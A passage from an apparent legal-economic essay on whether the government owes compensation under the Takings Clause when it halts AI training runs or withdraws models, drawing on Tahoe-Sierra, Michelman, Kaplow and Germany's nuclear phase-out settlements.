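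For an unfinished model, the best denominator is usually the run, including its checkpoint and its chance of success. For a finished one, it is the model, or the set of models that customers buy as one product.

#### Drawing the lines for advantage

An owner can't define the property by what an order covers, so the two disabled models are not a separate asset just because Anthropic kept its other models on sale during the June order. For the same reason, Anthropic could not successfully claim that the right to serve foreign customers is a separate piece of property that the Commerce Department took in full. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also use the same underlying model, so Anthropic could not count them as two assets just because they have different names and safeguards.

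A developer might instead place each model in its own subsidiary. If the subsidiary owned nothing else, an order against the model would take nearly everything the claimant had. Corporate law normally respects this structure, and companies have many legitimate reasons to use subsidiaries, such as raising money for one project.

Separate ownership can have consequences. If the Murrs' plumbing company had kept Lot F, the exception for separately owned lots would probably have let the family sell Lot E. Kennedy stressed that the family had brought the lots under common ownership voluntarily, after the rules took effect.

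But a developer that creates a subsidiary the week after a federal warning would be dividing its property to strengthen its takings claim, as Kennedy feared landowners would do by moving lot lines. A court should ask when the developer formed the subsidiary, whether the subsidiary has its own investors or lenders, and whether it pays a market price for the parent's chips and staff. A subsidiary that outside investors had financed years earlier would have a good claim to separate treatment, but one with no employees, whose parent could take back the weights at any time, would not.

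The government could also manipulate the boundaries of the asset. Congress might pass a law that treats all of a developer's models as a single "AI system," then restrict the newest one and argue that the system had kept most of its value. Kennedy's objection to legally merging scattered land should apply to that law.

### The same loss against each asset

The halted run in the earlier example was worth $5.2 billion, and the order cost the company $3.9 billion. Suppose the company's model family is worth $100 billion and the company is worth $965 billion, the value Fortune (2026) reported for Anthropic after a funding round.

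| Asset | Value before the order | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | $5.2 billion | 75% |
| Finished model, if the run succeeds | $10 billion | 39% |
| Model family | $100 billion | 3.9% |
| Company | $965 billion | 0.4% |

The 39 percent figure is misleading because it compares the loss with the $10 billion the model would be worth after a successful run. The company owned only the run when the order arrived, and the $3.9 billion loss already allows for the chance of failure and the cost of finishing.

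Of the remaining figures, only the 75 percent loss exceeds half, and the Federal Circuit said in *CCA* that it knew of no taking based on a loss of less than half. The choice between the run and the family would therefore probably decide the case. If the court compared the loss with the value of the family, the loss would have to be more than $50 billion to exceed half.

A court must also use the same asset in the numerator and the denominator. Suppose an order destroys a model worth $20 billion, and customers who switch add $8 billion to the value of the developer's other models. The loss is 100 percent if the asset is the destroyed model, or 12 percent if it is a $100 billion family that included that model. Dividing the net loss of $12 billion by the model's $20 billion value would wrongly give 60 percent, because it compares the family's loss with the value of one member.

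#### The start-up and the diversified firm

Suppose the government halts identical training runs at a start-up and a large technology company, and each loses $3.9 billion. If the start-up owns nothing else, it has lost 75 percent of its property whichever asset the court chooses. But a court that compares the large company's loss with the value of the whole company would put that loss at 0.4 percent.

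One defense of this result is that the Takings Clause is meant to prevent the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens." The halt could bankrupt the start-up, while the large company could cover the loss from other income. The large company might also sell its other models to some of the customers who would have bought the new one. A rule that ignored these differences would pay large companies for losses that hardly affect them.

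The Takings Clause protects property regardless of its owner's wealth. If officials seize a car, they owe its value even if the owner has 50 others. A company's size is also a poor guide to who bears the loss, since an investor with small stakes in 100 start-ups may be better protected than an employee who holds most of her savings in one giant company's shares. And if courts always compared the loss with the value of the whole company, officials could halt the largest developers' runs without paying, but might owe compensation for the same order against a small developer.

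The difference is fair when the large company's other property reduces the harm, as when customers move to another of its models, but unfair when the company merely has enough money to absorb the loss. The first condition resembles Kennedy's question about whether the lots made each other more valuable. A court that compared the loss with the run or the product line for both companies could account for the reduced harm without making compensation depend on wealth.

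### A ban that ends

A similar problem arises with time. If an order lasts six months, the developer would like to treat those six months as the whole asset, because it has lost all use of the model for that period.

Landowners at Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, tried this argument. The lake is unusually clear because it contains few of the nutrients that feed algae, but building on the surrounding slopes had increased nutrient runoff. From August 1981 to April 1984, a regional agency banned virtually all construction on the most sensitive land while it wrote a development plan. The plaintiffs, who included about 400 owners of vacant lots, argued that they had lost all economic use of their land for 32 months and that *Lucas* therefore required payment.

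The owners lost 6–3 in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Justice Stevens wrote that a court can't separate a 32-month segment from the rest of an owner's rights and then ask whether the government took all of it. Under that method, every delay would count as a total ban, even an ordinary wait for a building permit. He reasoned that ownership of land extends over time as well as area, and that a temporary ban can't make land worthless because the land "will recover value as soon as the prohibition is lifted."

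The U.S. Supreme Court held that temporary bans could still be takings and that courts should judge them under *Penn Central*, with duration as one factor. It suggested that a moratorium longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism." The Tahoe owners could not benefit from the *Penn Central* test because they had expressly given up any claim under it.

In dissent, Chief Justice Rehnquist counted the ban as lasting almost six years, because a court order based on the agency's own environmental standards had kept the owners from building until 1987. He argued that the owners were in the same position as if the government had leased their land for six years to keep it empty, which it would have had to pay for. He also warned that officials could call any ban temporary and keep extending it. The "permanent" ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years before the legislature relaxed it.

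#### When the value does not come back

Stevens's point about recovery holds for a vacant lot but not for an asset that becomes obsolete during the ban. If the price of a model's capability falls 13-fold a year, the model keeps only about 0.1 percent of its price after 32 months. Even if the price falls 5-fold a year, the model keeps only about 1.4 percent.

For comparison, suppose a piece of land earns the same rent every year forever, and an appraiser discounts future rent at 5 percent a year. The share of its value that comes from the first 32 months is:

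1 − 1.05^(−32/12) ≈ 12%

By the earlier estimate, the Fable 5 order took about the same share of the model's remaining revenue in 19 days. On these assumptions, the order was as severe for the model as a 32-month building ban is for land. A ban would have to last about 14 years to take half the land's value, while an order would take half the model's value in about 99 days.

The model would have become obsolete eventually, but without the order the developer would have sold access to it until then. The government could better object that the developer may still use the weights inside the company or to help train a successor, while land under a complete building ban has no comparable use.

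A court can account for obsolescence without abandoning *Tahoe-Sierra*. Under the method from *CCA*, which uses the asset's whole life as the denominator, a 32-month order takes nearly all of the model's value. The developer could reasonably ask the court to treat such an order as permanent, even if it is labeled temporary. The one-year mark that Stevens mentioned would also be far too late for a model, because at a 13-fold annual decline its price would already have fallen 92 percent.

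Stevens also opposed automatic payment because officials might rush their decisions if the government had to pay for every day of delay. This concern applies strongly to AI. An agency investigating a suspected danger could let a model back on the market before it understood the problem, to limit the bill. Stevens also thought a moratorium was fairer because it protected every affected owner from the others' construction while the agency planned. This is Holmes's reciprocity of advantage again, and it makes an industry-wide halt easier to defend than an order against one company.

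The Tahoe agency benefited from a trial court's finding that it had worked diligently and in good faith. Stevens suggested that the owners might have had a case if the agency had been stalling. Courts should examine an agency's diligence more closely when the asset is a model, because a month of delay would take about 19 percent of the model's remaining revenue, while a year of delay would take only about 5 percent of the land's value.

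## Whether the public should pay even when the Constitution does not require it

A developer that loses 40 percent of a model's value would probably get nothing from a court, but Congress could still choose to pay it. Legislatures have compensated owners voluntarily before, as Virginia did with its cedar law and Massachusetts with its fire statute. Whether Congress should do the same for AI developers depends partly on fairness and partly on how the prospect of payment would affect the behavior of developers and officials.

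### Michelman, Sax and Epstein

*Property, Utility, and Fairness* (Michelman 1967) proposed comparing two costs. Settlement costs are the time, effort and resources it takes to agree on compensation for the owner and everyone with a similar claim. Demoralization costs arise when the government doesn't pay. They include the distress of the losers and their sympathizers, and the production lost because people who fear the same treatment work and invest less. Under this test, the government should pay when demoralization costs are higher than settlement costs. If both are higher than the measure's net benefit, the government should abandon the measure.

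Suppose withdrawing a model would bring a net benefit of $3 billion. Refusing to pay the developer would scare investors away from projects worth $1 billion, and settling its claim would cost $100 million in legal and appraisal fees. The government should withdraw the model and pay. If the order instead affected thousands of small companies whose losses were hard to value, settling their claims might cost more than $1 billion, and the government should not pay them.

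Michelman reasoned that a loss the government causes discourages people more than an earthquake does because a majority can choose its victims. People can insure against random accidents, but anyone who might be the majority's next victim will worry about exploitation and spend effort guarding against it. He offered this as an assumption behind existing practice and did not try to prove it.

On this theory, the case for payment is stronger when the loss is large, easy to measure and confined to a few owners who get no benefit in return. It is also stronger when the government's action may not be worthwhile, because paying shows that the government believes the benefits exceed the costs. By these criteria, Anthropic would have a fairly strong case for payment over the Fable 5 order, which bound one company and brought a doubtful gain in safety. The case would be weaker for an industry-wide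 halt because each company would also benefit from the restrictions on the others, which courts call reciprocity of advantage.

The theory is hard to apply because nobody can measure demoralization. Michelman conceded that owners could not say how discouraged they would be, and would have reasons to exaggerate. He also offered a fairness test based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. *The concept of property and the takings clause* (Wenar, 1997) explains that, under this test, the government need not pay if a rational loser could see that such decisions benefit people like him over the long run. A developer might accept an unpaid halt if officials applied the same evidence standard to everyone.

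The law professor Joseph Sax focused on the government's role rather than the owner's feelings. According to Miceli and Segerson's *Regulatory Takings* (2011), Sax argued in 1964 that the government should pay when it acquires resources for its own enterprises, but not when it arbitrates between private parties whose uses conflict. In 1971 he added that it owes nothing for regulating costs that owners impose on others. An order that protects hospitals from a model's users would be arbitration, so the developer would get nothing. An order that freed a company's chips for a military project would look more like an acquisition.

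Sax's distinction explains Brandeis's result without requiring anyone to call the owner's activity noxious. But almost every activity burdens somebody, as Fischel objected, so a government could describe nearly any restriction as arbitration. Wenar objects instead that both Sax and Michelman replace the constitutional word "property" with economic value or welfare. That objection is serious for a judge interpreting the Takings Clause, but it matters less to a legislature, which can choose to pay for any loss.

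Richard Epstein, also a law professor, argues that a government has no more rights against an owner than another citizen would, so it must pay whenever it interferes with any property right, unless it is stopping a wrong such as a nuisance. He favors this rule partly because companies spend money lobbying for laws that hurt their competitors. Wenar gives the example of paper companies seeking a ban on plastic milk containers. An AI company might similarly press officials to withdraw a rival's model. But Epstein's rule would also rule out most zoning and minimum wage laws, which is a lot to give up to discourage lobbying.

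The three theories differ most over a precautionary halt, where officials stop a run that has harmed nobody and probably never would. Epstein would make the government pay, because a small risk is not yet a wrong. Sax would probably not, since the government is protecting other people and acquiring nothing. Michelman's answer would depend on how many useful projects investors would abandon after seeing the developer go unpaid.

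### How payment can encourage a bad investment

Suppose a model costs $6 billion to build and will earn $10 billion unless the government bans it. There is a 50 percent chance of a ban, and the ban would be justified because the model would do more harm than good. The expected earnings are:

50% × $10 billion = $5 billion

This is $1 billion less than the model costs, so nobody should build it. But if the government promises to pay the full $10 billion after a ban, the developer receives $10 billion either way, so it will build the model and make a profit of $4 billion. Taxpayers pay $5 billion on average, and society as a whole loses $1 billion. Without the promise, the developer would build only if the chance of a ban were below 40 percent, which is also when the model is worth building.

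Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) showed in *The Taking of Land* that paying landowners nothing is efficient, and paying them in full is not, when their investment does not affect whether the government takes the land. The problem with full payment is moral hazard, meaning that people take more risk when someone else will bear the loss.

Miceli and Segerson point out that compensation does not have this effect if the payment stays the same however much the owner invests. The government could pay a landowner what the land would be worth with a sensible amount of building on it, and ignore any excess. This solution is less useful for AI because an untrained model, unlike undeveloped land, has no value. In the example, the sensible investment is zero, so the payment would be zero.

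Paying nothing can also distort investment if a developer can influence the chance of a ban. In Miceli and Segerson's model, an owner who expects too little compensation may overinvest to make the property too valuable to take. A developer could do this by getting hospitals and power companies to depend on its model before officials finish assessing it.

#### Kaplow and the risk of legal change

Kaplow, in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), applied similar reasoning to changes in law generally. The government doesn't compensate a company that builds a factory and loses money because customers change their minds. Kaplow saw little reason to treat a change in government policy differently. Companies already bear the loss from some legal changes, such as when judges change the rules on liability.

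According to Adler in *Legal Transitions*, Kaplow's two main points are that investors who must bear the cost of a desirable new law have a reason to prepare for it, and that they can protect themselves through insurance. A developer that expected officials to ban models without biological-weapons filters would build the filters early, and its shareholders could reduce their risk by owning shares in other industries. Kaplow, in *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, argues that public relief is inefficient even if private insurance is imperfect, because relief protects people from the effects of their own choices. According to *Uncompensated Takings*, a Texas Law Review article, prominent scholars have extended the insurance argument to property that the government seizes outright.

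Kaplow's argument is persuasive for investors who knew the risk and could spread it. But insurance against a withdrawal order might be hard to buy, since the insurer would have to predict how a particular administration will treat a particular company. And as Adler describes it, Kaplow's case against relief assumes that the new law is desirable. If officials ban a harmless model, no one benefits when investors foresee the ban and stay away.

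### What a government might do if it never had to pay

Blume and colleagues recognized an exception for a government with "fiscal illusion," meaning one that counts costs only when they appear in its own budget. Suppose a ban would prevent $1 billion of harm but destroy a model worth $10 billion. If the government pays nothing, it counts only the $1 billion benefit and imposes the ban. Having to pay $10 billion would probably lead it to leave the model alone, which is the better decision.

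A duty to pay can also lead officials to ban too few models. The harm that a ban prevents doesn't appear in the budget either, and voters rarely thank officials for preventing it. Officials facing a $10 billion bill this year might therefore refuse to ban a model that was likely to cause $12 billion of harm later. The argument from fiscal illusion supports some payment, but it doesn't show that full payment would lead to the right number of bans.

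Payment might also discourage officials from targeting companies they dislike. Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon does not prove that the Fable 5 order was retaliation, but it shows why other developers might worry. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, a June 2026 Volokh Conspiracy post about a proposal for the government to take half of the big AI companies' stock, warns supporters to imagine their opponents holding the same power. The post accepts restrictions on dangerous uses, but its warning applies to those too, since the next administration may disagree about which companies are dangerous.

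Compensation would only partly protect a company from an official determined to hurt it, because the money comes from taxpayers and the official might not mind spending it. Clear standards and quick access to a judge would probably protect the company better.

Owners who expect no payment may also hide evidence. Miceli and Segerson describe landowners who cut their timber early or conceal a rare animal before the government can declare the land a protected habitat. A developer in the same position might rush a release or stop testing for dangerous abilities.

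### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany has paid power companies for closing nuclear plants early. In 2002 it passed a law to phase out nuclear power. The law capped the electricity each plant could still produce but set no closing date, and companies could transfer unused amounts to newer plants. This was meant to let the companies recover their investments and make a reasonable profit. In late 2010 a new government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years.

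On March 11, 2011, a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. That summer Germany canceled the extension and set fixed closing dates for the first time. E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, three of the country's four largest power suppliers, challenged the law through their nuclear subsidiaries.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* upheld most of it. The court held that the law was not an expropriation, because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired the plants. Brandeis had made the same point about the coal. But under German law, a restriction that falls short of expropriation must still be proportionate, and the legislature may have to soften it with money or in some other way. The court treated three kinds of loss differently:

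- **The canceled 12-year extension.** The companies got nothing for this lost production. The extension was a recent political decision, and they had not earned it through their own investment.
- **The electricity promised in 2002.** RWE and Vattenfall could not use up their amounts before the new closing dates, while their competitors could. Vattenfall would lose about 30 percent of its original allowance. The legislature had to fix this, but any payment did not have to equal the full value.
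- **Money spent because of the extension.** The legislature had to provide compensation for investments that companies had made between October 28, 2010, when parliament approved the extension, and March 16, 2011, when the government announced a moratorium. Anyone who invested before the vote did so at their own risk.

The government had to pay for those few months of investment despite the danger of nuclear power. But the court let parliament respond to Fukushima without any new evidence that German plants were unsafe. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), a country judging a high-risk technology can give weight to an event that changes only the public's awareness of a risk. A German developer might therefore find it hard to argue that an accident at another AI company was no reason to stop its own model.

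Parliament's first attempt at compensation failed. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) explains that the new law never took effect because it depended on a European Commission decision that never came. The law was also inadequate because companies had to try to sell their unused amounts to competitors before claiming money, without knowing what terms they would have to accept.

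In March 2021 the German government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Vattenfall would get €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's subsidiary €42.5 million, and that the companies would drop all their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's international arbitration claim. Most of the money was for lost electricity. RWE (2021) put its lost production at 25.9 terawatt-hours, priced at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, or about €860 million. The payments to EnBW and E.ON covered investments made around the 2010 extension, according to Greentech Media's *Germany Settles Nuclear Phase-Out Legal Disputes for $2.9B*.

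The total was about an eighth of the €19 billion that the companies were reportedly claiming in 2016 (Clean Energy Wire took the figure from a German newspaper). Paying it did not delay the phase-out. In a statement quoted in Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*, the ministries kept the end of 2022 as the deadline for the last plant.

The German approach allows partial compensation, which American takings law mostly does not. Germany paid for broken assurances and left the companies to bear much of the remaining loss. Anthropic would have only a modest claim for broken assurances, because officials' failure to object to the Fable 5 release date was a much weaker assurance than a vote of parliament. Its complaint that competitors could keep selling would probably be stronger.

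### Designs for a compensation statute

Congress could write its own compensation rule for AI, as long as developers still received at least what the Takings Clause requires. The table applies four possible rules to the $6 billion model with a 50 percent chance of a justified ban.

| Rule | Developer's expected profit | Taxpayers' expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | −$1 billion | $0 |
| Payment of the model's full value | $4 billion | $5 billion |
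| Payment of sunk cost | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Payment only for an unjustified ban | −$1 billion | $0 |

If the government pays nothing, developers have a reason to avoid models it is likely to ban, and officials can act quickly in an emergency. But officials also have less reason to wait for strong evidence, because the government owes nothing even when a ban is a mistake.

Sunk cost is the money a developer has already spent and can't recover. Refunding it would make the bad investment in the example profitable, as would any payment above $2 billion. The refund sounds fair because it returns the company's money without adding any profit from the banned model, but it rewards spending, so a developer would have a reason to charge as many of its research costs as possible to the run most likely to be stopped. Congress could reduce this problem by following the German court and refunding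 only what a developer spent after an official assurance and before a warning. This would reward developers for seeking assurances early, though officials might become reluctant to give them.

Arbitration, which the pesticide statute uses for trade secrets, could settle the amount faster than a lawsuit. Musser recommends a similar mechanism for AI disclosure laws, partly because courts would be less likely to strike down a law that offers a way to claim compensation, or to second-guess an arbitrator's figure. In Michelman's terms, arbitration lowers settlement costs, making payment worthwhile in more cases. Arbitration also rewards companies that keep good records of what a model cost and earned. But an arbitrator still needs a rule for deciding which losses deserve payment. Congress would also have to find a source of money. Under the pesticide statute, a competitor pays for the data it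 uses, but nobody uses a withdrawn model. One option is a levy on other developers, some of which would gain the withdrawn model's customers.

Besides cash compensation, Kaplow (2003) considers exempting existing investments and phasing in a new rule. Either could suit a general licensing law, but an exemption for existing models would defeat the purpose of an order against a model that is already dangerous.

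#### Payment only if the danger proves unfounded

The last rule in the table comes from Miceli and Segerson, who would make the government pay in full for an inefficient restriction and nothing for an efficient one. In their theory, this leads officials to avoid unjustified bans, because those are expensive, and developers to avoid projects that are likely to justify a ban.

The rule matters most when officials make mistakes. Suppose the $6 billion model has a 10 percent chance of a justified ban and a 35 percent chance of a mistaken one. Without compensation, its expected earnings are $5.5 billion, and the developer won't build it. If the government pays for mistaken bans, expected earnings rise to $9 billion and the developer will build the model, as it should.

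Miceli and Segerson think the same rule explains much of existing law. In their view, a use is noxious when restricting it is efficient, and a regulation goes "too far" when it is inefficient. This reading reconciles Brandeis with Holmes, but it is hard to reconcile with *Lingle*, the gasoline-rent case, in which the Supreme Court said that a law's effectiveness does not show whether it is a taking. Congress could still adopt the rule.

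A rule that pays for unfounded orders would have to define "unfounded." Suppose a run has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and officials are right to stop it. In 99 cases out of 100 the catastrophe would not have happened, so a rule based on hindsight would usually make the government pay for a sensible decision. Often nobody would find out whether the catastrophe would have happened, because the halted model would never exist. A better test is whether the order was reasonable given the evidence that officials had, or could easily have obtained, when they issued it.

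That standard would require the government to show its evidence to someone, such as an arbitrator with a security clearance. It would also reward officials for investigating before they act. In the Fable 5 case, they would have had a reason to compare the model with its rivals before June 12.
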